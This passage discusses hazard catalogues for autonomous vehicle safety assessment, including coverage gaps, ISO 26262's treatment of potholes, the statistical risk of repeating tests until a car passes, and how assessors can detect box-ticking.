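Catalogues also reveal gaps in image collections. Zendel and colleagues checked collections against their list of stereo vision hazards and found many conditions that none of the collections contained. The average error rates of stereo vision programs could not have revealed these gaps.

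The main objection is that a team may concentrate on completing the form and stop thinking about the car. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 26262 considers potholes only if the specification requires the car to respond to them, such as by slowing down. Otherwise, hitting a pothole at full speed does not count as a malfunction, so a team can follow the procedure correctly and never discuss potholes. A catalogue with an entry for potholes would help here, because it would prompt somebody to ask why the specification leaves them out.

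Evidence from other industries supports both sides. The Finnish experiments show that HAZOP finds many of the hazards behind real accidents, but the offshore study describes how its repetition bores analysts. Neither compared teams with and without a catalogue.

A maker can also meet a statistical target by repeating a test until a car passes by luck. Suppose a car is slightly worse than its limit and has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test drive. If the maker tests five versions in turn, none safer than the first, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one passes. Betschinske and colleagues warn that extending a failed test creates the same problem. A safety case should therefore report every attempt, including the failures.

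An assessor can check for box-ticking by choosing a few entries at random and asking what the team did about them. For low sun, a useful answer would include the test results, the software version, and how the car recognises that the sun is blinding its camera, rather than just the word "considered". The assessor should also ask which entries the team added itself. If the list is identical to a published catalogue, the team has probably not looked for threats specific to its own car and roads.
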